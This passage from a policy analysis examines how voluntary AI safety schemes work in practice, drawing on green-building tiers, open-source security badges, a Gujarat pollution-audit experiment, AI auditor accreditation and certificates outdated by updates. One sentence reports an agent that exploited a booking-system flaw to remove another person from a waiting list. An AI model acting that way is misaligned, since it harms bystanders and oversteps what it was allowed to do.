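The calculation also assumes that each developer can see what the other did. If cheating goes unnoticed for several rounds, it becomes more profitable. A guaranteed penalty of more than $40 million for releasing early would remove the incentive to cheat. An insurer or regulator could add such a penalty to a voluntary pledge.

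A larger group is more fragile if one company's breach releases all the others. If each of six developers has a 90% chance of keeping its promise in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance that all six do is 53%. OpenAI and Anthropic already have clauses in their policies that tie some of their safeguards to what rivals do. These clauses protect a careful company from losing to a careless one, but they also mean that one company's breach can lead others to weaken their safeguards.

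Competition can also discourage disclosure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company documenting its system's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors useful material, while a rival that says little avoids this risk. Developers may therefore prefer a private audit to a public one, even when they have nothing unusual to hide.

### What tiers do to behaviour

The best evidence on how firms respond to tiers comes from LEED, the American green building rating. A building earns points for features such as water efficiency and indoor air quality, and its total determines its level. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) examined 5,238 new buildings rated under a version with 69 possible points and found far more buildings just above each threshold than just below.

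| Level | Buildings one point short | Buildings exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Silver (33 points) | 66 | 494 |
| Gold (39 points) | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum (52 points) | 1 | 65 |

The 39th point, which earns gold, should make about as much difference to a building's performance as the 38th, so builders probably wanted the label. Government, commercial and non-profit owners all showed the pattern. As a check, Matisoff and colleagues looked at 43 points, where no level begins, and found no significant jump.

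They then estimated how many buildings would have received each score without the tiers, by leaving out the scores nearest the thresholds and fitting a smooth curve to the rest. They concluded that almost 19% of the buildings scored higher because of the tiers, which suggests that a label can persuade builders to do a little more.

But the estimate assumes that the extra buildings at each threshold would otherwise have scored lower, and some might have scored higher. The smooth curve implies about 2,030 buildings with 41 to 51 points, but there were only 1,118. Platinum also had slightly fewer buildings than the curve implies, so the missing buildings had not moved up to it. Some builders who would have reached 44 points without the tiers may therefore have stopped at 39, because the next five points would not have earned a better label. The curve is too uncertain to show whether the tiers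 raised scores more than they lowered them.

Other evidence supports the idea that builders aim for a label. In a 2007 study cited in Gabe's *Market Implications of Operational Performance Variability*, Corbett and Muthulingam tentatively concluded that organisations choose a level first and then decide how far to exceed it. Among 30,000 later projects scored on a different points scale, the most common gold score was exactly the minimum and the most common silver score was one point above the silver minimum, according to an article in *Building Enclosure*.

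A higher total score may not improve what the sponsor cares about most. Clay compared energy use in American federal buildings before and after LEED retrofits with energy use in similar buildings. The retrofits produced no significant savings on average, although buildings with higher energy scores did become more efficient. Part of the problem was that owners could earn points in other areas, so a good label did not always mean a good energy score.

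An AI scheme that added up points would encourage the same behaviour. A developer might publish excellent documentation to make up for weak protection of its model weights. Minimum requirements for each serious risk would prevent this, though developers might then do only the minimum for every risk. Many firms will do just enough to reach a level, so where the thresholds are set matters more than how many levels there are.

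### The OpenSSF Best Practices Badge

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, runs a free badge scheme for open-source projects, so it shows what happens when the fixed cost of certification is very low. A project answers a public questionnaire and can earn a passing, silver or gold badge. Its answers are mostly self-declared, although software fills in some of them and can override some false ones.

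In *Best Practices Badge Project Graduation paperwork* (Wheeler, 2026), the scheme's longtime technical lead estimates that about 20% of participating projects reach the passing level. BSSw's *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge Program* gives a full breakdown for May 2023. The more recent figures come from different months of 2026.

| | May 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered projects | 5,735 | 11,869 (September) |
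| Passing or higher | 1,019 | About 20%, or roughly 2,400 |
| Silver or higher | 48 | At least 80 |
| Gold | 18 | About 80 (February) |

The registration total is from OpenSSF's *11869 Projects*, and the gold figure is from Gurudasani's *Civil Infrastructure Platform Achieves OpenSSF Best Practices Gold Badge*. Gold projects must also meet the silver criteria, so the gold figure is also the minimum for silver. The number of gold projects has more than quadrupled since 2023 but is still less than 1% of registered projects. Registered projects are a small fraction of all open source software, so uptake across all open source software is even lower.

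About four in five projects on OpenSSF's register have not reached even the first badge level, "passing", although there is no fee. Their maintainers still have to do the work, and many are volunteers with no customer who would pay more for a badge. The register listed the security tool OSSEC at 99% of the passing level and Ruby on Rails, a popular system for building websites, at 94%. Almost no LEED building stopped so close to a threshold. A few examples can't establish why these projects stopped, but they would have less reason to finish if the badge had little commercial value.

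Moving from passing to silver was especially hard in 2023, when only 5% of passing projects had silver. BSSw reports that applicants had to justify their answers in writing for one criterion at the passing level and 38 at silver. More than a third of silver projects had gone on to gold, perhaps because the few that reached silver were already unusually committed.

The smallest projects face a different obstacle to reaching gold. According to Gurudasani, gold requires that at least two people be able to keep the project going and that someone other than the author review at least half of all proposed changes. A person working alone can't meet these requirements, however good the software is. A scheme for AI agents would have the same problem if its top level required separate teams for building and testing, unless small firms could share a reviewer.

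Automation is a cheaper way to help small builders. OpenSSF now has a second three-level series, the Baseline, with a shorter list of mandatory security requirements. Wheeler (2026), in *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System*, explains that projects on the code-hosting site GitHub automatically meet the requirement for an extra check at login, because GitHub already requires one for everyone. Companies that supply AI models could similarly make logging or spending limits the default for agents. Thousands of small builders would then adopt the practice without applying for anything.

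### When a date speeds adoption

A target date works best when missing it has consequences. *Study* (2008), a trade-press article, reports that Darnall argued that specific and challenging goals improve performance. Darnall and Sides combined the results of nine earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes. The target dates in the older schemes and the Seoul pledge suggest that a specific goal helps but is not enough.

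| Date | Possible law behind it | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear training, end of 1986 | Yes, a postponed rule | Each utility | All programmes "ready", on a lenient measure |
| English homes, 2010 step | Yes | Every builder | Took effect as planned |
| English homes, 2016 step | Yes, until the government dropped it | Every builder | Never took effect |
| 33/50, 1995 | No rule tied to the target | No particular company | Met early, partly because of an existing trend |
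| Seoul frameworks, February 2025 | No | Each signatory | 12 of 20 published by March |

A legal deadline prompts firms to act early only if they believe the law will take effect. Suppose a builder can adopt a practice now for $100,000, or wait and pay $160,000 to adopt it in a hurry if the law takes effect and nothing if it doesn't. The builder should adopt early only if it thinks the law has more than a 62.5% chance of taking effect. A government that keeps changing the rule can push that estimate below the threshold long before it formally drops the deadline, as probably happened with zero carbon homes.

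Interim steps can make the final date more believable, especially if the first becomes law on time. They also reveal problems early. The second English energy step was late and much smaller than planned, which gave builders good reason to doubt the third. But without a penalty or a firm commitment to the next step, an interim target may only show that the scheme is behind.

Naming who is responsible for meeting a target helps even without a law. The Seoul deadline applied to named companies, so it was easy to list those that missed it. When a target covers a share of all agent builders, no particular builder is responsible for meeting it. But a sponsor could give a few large platforms or buyers a deadline for requiring certificates from the builders they deal with, and anyone could then see which platforms or buyers had missed it.

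Deadlines also favour whatever a firm can finish quickly. A developer can publish a framework or hire an auditor in a few weeks, but may need years to rebuild its security. Short deadlines are useful for the first steps, but harder practices need more time and a measure that a document alone can't satisfy.

### What an industry endorsement adds

Firms learn from an endorsement that a scheme exists and that their industry takes it seriously. On the available evidence, endorsements alone do little to increase adoption. Business groups supported Cyber Essentials from the start, yet few British businesses have heard of it. The building industry publicly backed zero carbon homes, but few private builders reached the top levels of the Code.

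Who sponsors a programme may affect which firms join. In *Sponsorship matters*, Darnall, Potoski and Prakash examine whether managers link the value of a programme's brand, and hence its sponsor, to what their most important stakeholders want. An AI company worried about regulation might value a government's approval most, while an agent builder might care more about a certificate that its customers' accountants recognise. The AICPA's partnership with AIUC could therefore be more useful to small builders than another endorsement from an AI company.

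An industry body has more influence when it makes adoption a condition of something firms already want. The American chemical association required members to adopt its Responsible Care code, and the nuclear insurer set a similar requirement for coverage. Such rules can raise uptake quickly, but Responsible Care suggests that members may adopt a code without reducing the harm it is supposed to address.

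The Frontier Model Forum could make outside audits a condition of membership, but its members can leave, and they would lose much less by leaving than a nuclear operator would by losing its insurance. An app store or model supplier would have more power over small builders than a trade association would, because a builder that refused its rule could lose access to customers or to the model its product needs.

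## How compliance is monitored

The operators of a voluntary scheme have to check whether the firms that join do what they promised. The main methods of checking differ in what they can detect, what they cost each firm and who sees the results.

| Method | What it detects best | Cost to each firm | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scorecard | Missing documents and missed public deadlines | Almost nothing | Everyone |
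| Self-assessment with sampling | Gaps the firm did not know about, and a few false answers | Low, such as the few hundred pounds charged for Cyber Essentials | The scheme |
| Periodic audit | Missing controls and poor records | High, at $300,000 or more for a frontier model | The firm, and sometimes its customers or regulator |
| Repeated technical testing | Unsafe behaviour that the tests provoke | Low once automated, high if it needs specialists | The tester and the firm |
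| Peer review | Weak management | Staff time lent to other firms' reviews | The firm and the peer body |
| Incident reporting | Harm that has already happened | Low until something goes wrong | The regulator or scheme |
| Whistleblowing | Deliberate concealment | Almost nothing until someone speaks up | The regulator, board or press |

Self-assessment, automated testing and incident reporting can cover thousands of small builders because they don't require an expert to visit each one. Public scorecards can't cover that many because somebody has to read every firm's documents. Wang and colleagues needed 480 judgements to score 16 companies on the White House commitments, so scoring 100,000 builders the same way would take three million.

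Peer review suits a small industry whose members face similar problems and expect to deal with one another for years, as nuclear operators do. Whistleblowing works better in large companies. Many employees at a frontier developer might notice that it had hidden a failed test, but a builder who works alone has no colleague to report the problem. Engineers working at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant exposed the sleeping operators whom INPO's evaluators had missed.

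Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing the harm. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports an example from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. That person might never have known why they lost their place. Reporting also requires somewhere to send the report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

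### What a 2% sample catches

Suppose that 5,000 builders hold a certificate based on their own declarations, and that the scheme audits a random 2% of them each year. That makes 100 audits. If every audit detects any false claim, the expected results are:

| Share of builders making false claims | Builders making them | Caught in a year | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| 10% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
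| 30% | 1,500 | 30 | 1,470 |

The scheme catches one false claimant in 50, however common false claims are. A builder that makes a false claim every year for five years has only a 9.6% chance of being audited. Real audits would also miss some false claims. If they missed three in ten, the scheme would catch seven of the 500 builders in the middle row.

A sample this small is also a weak deterrent. The invented ten-person builder in the earlier example would save $20,000 a year by claiming practices it didn't follow. With a 2% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed

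*$20,000 / 0.02 = $1 million*

to make honesty the cheaper choice. That is two-thirds of the builder's annual revenue, and most voluntary schemes can do little more than withdraw the certificate.

Random audits are better than targeted ones for measuring how common false claims are. If 10 of 100 random audits find a false claim, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%, which is precise enough for a sponsor to decide whether self-declaration is working. To catch more offenders, the scheme could direct some audits at builders that have attracted complaints or failed automated tests. If half of those builders had made false claims, 60 targeted audits would catch about 30 of them, and the other 40 audits, chosen at random, would catch about four more. The scheme should keep some random audits, because otherwise a builder with no complaints or failed tests would know it wouldn't be audited.

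If each audit costs $5,000, auditing 100 of the 5,000 certified builders would cost the scheme $500,000, or $100 per certified builder. Auditing all of them would cost $25 million. There are only six frontier developers, so a scheme can audit every one each year and does not need to sample companies. The auditor would instead sample material within each company, such as its models, training logs and release decisions.

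### Scorecards of frontier developers

Outsiders can also grade large developers without their permission. The best-known example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of experts gives each company letter grades based on public documents and the company's answers to a questionnaire. Letter grades can reflect the quality of a safety policy in more detail than the ones and zeros that Wang and colleagues used, but they depend more on who is judging.

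Both methods depend on what companies choose to disclose, and private checks don't yet fill the gaps. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that outside evaluators mostly examine particular abilities and safeguards, and found little evidence of outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks.

Gomez and colleagues propose that each developer set up an internal audit department that reports directly to the board, as is standard in banks and listed companies. Such a department could see far more than the public and would pose less of a security risk than an outside firm. However, its staff might find it hard to stay independent of their employer, and the public would have to trust the board's account of the results.

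### The Gujarat experiment

An outside audit doesn't rely on what a company publishes, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on this issuer-pays arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

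Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. Auditors needed qualified staff, had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements properly, and some auditors were evidently inventing the numbers.

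The experiment covered 473 plants. A random half continued under the usual system, while the rest had four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
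4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The four changes cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

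Auditors reported pollution about 0.10 standard deviations higher at plants with the new rules than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) But when the researchers measured pollution themselves about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new rules. A regulator that looked only at the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse.

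The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The fall came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a statistically insignificant change. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the effect look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

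The experiment tested the four changes only as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomize them separately.

### What Gujarat implies for AI audits

The White House Accord and AIUC-1 both let companies choose their auditors. In Gujarat, such an arrangement badly distorted even a routine measurement by qualified people. The case also suggests that licensing auditors and making companies change them every few years may not be enough to prevent this.

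The recommendations to California's governor included letting the state assign auditors, which corresponds to the first of the four changes. Duflo and colleagues warn that random assignment would not be enough if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. Back-checks alone would also be weak, because an auditor could still win business by being known as lenient.

Parts of the package would be hard to apply to frontier AI developers. A second team can measure a chimney's smoke ten days later with the same equipment, but an AI developer may have changed its model by then. Two honest auditors can also disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. There are few qualified AI auditors, while 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. The Indian regulator could also punish plants, and about one in ten had its water or electricity cut off in the year before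 the study, whereas the Accord has no comparable penalty.

A certification scheme for AI agents could collect a standard fee from every builder, assign the testers itself and keep a copy of each agent exactly as tested. A second tester could then repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version. The scheme owner could introduce this without a new law, but builders might switch to a rival certificate that still lets them choose their tester.

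### Who checks the auditors

Existing efforts to improve AI auditing focus on accreditation. Accreditation lets buyers rule out unqualified firms, but the Gujarat auditors were also officially certified.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO (2025), it adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, because auditors of AI need specialised knowledge and clear rules. India's accreditation board, NABCB, had added these requirements to its checklist for applicants by April 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, 2026).

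UKAS is Britain's accreditation body. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance, which covers audits, testing and other checks. UKAS had not accredited any certifications for AI assurance, according to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*. UKAS was then running a pilot in which seven certifiers were close to finishing and 12 more had applied. Its assessors watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

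BSI was the first certifier to gain UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025, though it is sometimes dated to January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported it. UKAS describes it as accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1 and does not mention the newer ISO/IEC 42006. At least two other certifiers, LRQA and ISOQAR, have since gained accreditation. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reports ISOQAR's. PECB (2026), which certifies individual auditors, says UKAS accredited it in August 2026.

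Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme accredits firms that test AI applications, which is closer to what buyers of AI agents need. It checks a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts a year. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) quotes the co-founder of Vulcan, a testing firm, as saying that many testers may simply run publicly available attack prompts against a client's system. He thought proper testing had to fit the application's own tools, data and likely attackers.

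The first five firms, including Vulcan and PwC Singapore, received accreditation in October 2026. Each is accredited only for particular kinds of testing, so buyers have to check that a firm's accreditation covers the system they want tested.

Britain is also trying to create an AI assurance profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes a group that started in June 2026 for an initial year and includes UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the group should deliver in that year, including a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for the information auditors need from companies. The information requirements could be the most useful, because even a skilled, honest auditor can miss a problem if the company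 withholds records.

The government has also put money into better measurement. In *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, Horton (2026) reported a £10.5 million investment in a centre at the National Physical Laboratory. She calls it a central pillar of the government's assurance fund. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in an OECD database, puts the fund at £11 million. If the whole investment came from the fund, only £500,000 was left for the other research and pilot projects the fund was meant to support.

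| Programme | Whom or what it covers | Delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Published in July 2025, in use by India's accreditation board |
| UKAS accreditation | The same certifiers | At least three accredited |
| Singapore's programme | Firms that test AI applications | Five accredited |
| UK consortium | People who work in AI assurance | Work under way, first results due by mid-2027 |
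| UK measurement centre | Testing methods | Launched |

These programmes have mostly delivered rules, institutions and a small number of accredited firms. Nobody has yet tested whether accredited AI auditors find more problems or report them more honestly than unaccredited ones. An accreditation body could test this with unannounced back-checks, which would reveal more than watching an auditor who knows an assessor is present.

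### Certificates overtaken by updates

A developer can change an AI agent the day after it passes an audit. In its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation warns buyers that an assessment covers the system at the time of testing, not later changes.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. Suppose that changes arrive at random, on average once every *T* days, and that a certificate or test result lasts *L* days. The expected share of that period in which the tested version is still the current one is

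*(T / L) × (1 − e^(−L/T))*.

| Average time between changes | Certificate renewed yearly | Retest every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days | 29% | 68% |
| 7 days | 2% | 8% |

Quarterly testing helps a lot if a system changes three or four times a year, but very little if an agent changes every week. An out-of-date certificate means that nobody has checked the agent's current version, which may not be dangerous, since many changes are harmless.

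A fixed-term certificate is the cheapest option, and it suits the parts of a company that change slowly. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of governance, which cover questions such as who can stop a release, to stay valid longest. Findings about monitoring and access controls go out of date faster, and findings about a model's behaviour fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to get round its safeguards. Audits of behaviour are also the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release, but they provide the most direct evidence of danger.

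The second option is to retest whenever something important changes. The scheme has to define which changes count as important. For agents, a sensible list would include a new underlying model, a new tool, wider access to data and the removal of a safeguard. The builder could run a standard set of automated tests within hours and send the results to the scheme. However, the builder might not always know that a retest was due, since a supplier can update the underlying model without changing its name. Builders may also avoid retests by describing a large change as a small one, so the scheme would need to compare versions in some of its random audits.

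Continuous monitoring of a system in use can reveal problems that no test covered, including those caused by a supplier's update. Singapore's new guide to testing agents recommends it along with retesting, and techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* calls for operators of essential services to move from one-off assessments to ongoing monitoring. But monitoring often detects a problem only after the agent has acted. It also requires access to logs that may contain customers' private data, and a builder that controls its own logs could leave out the worst events.

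For small builders, the most practical combination is probably a yearly certificate for the company's procedures and automated retests after important changes. The agent's hosting platform could do the monitoring, since it already handles the traffic and could spread the cost over thousands of customers. Frontier developers can afford continuous auditing, and they need it because a new model can be dangerous inside the company before its release. For both groups, a public register could show the version tested beside the version in use, so buyers could see whether the certificate was out of date.
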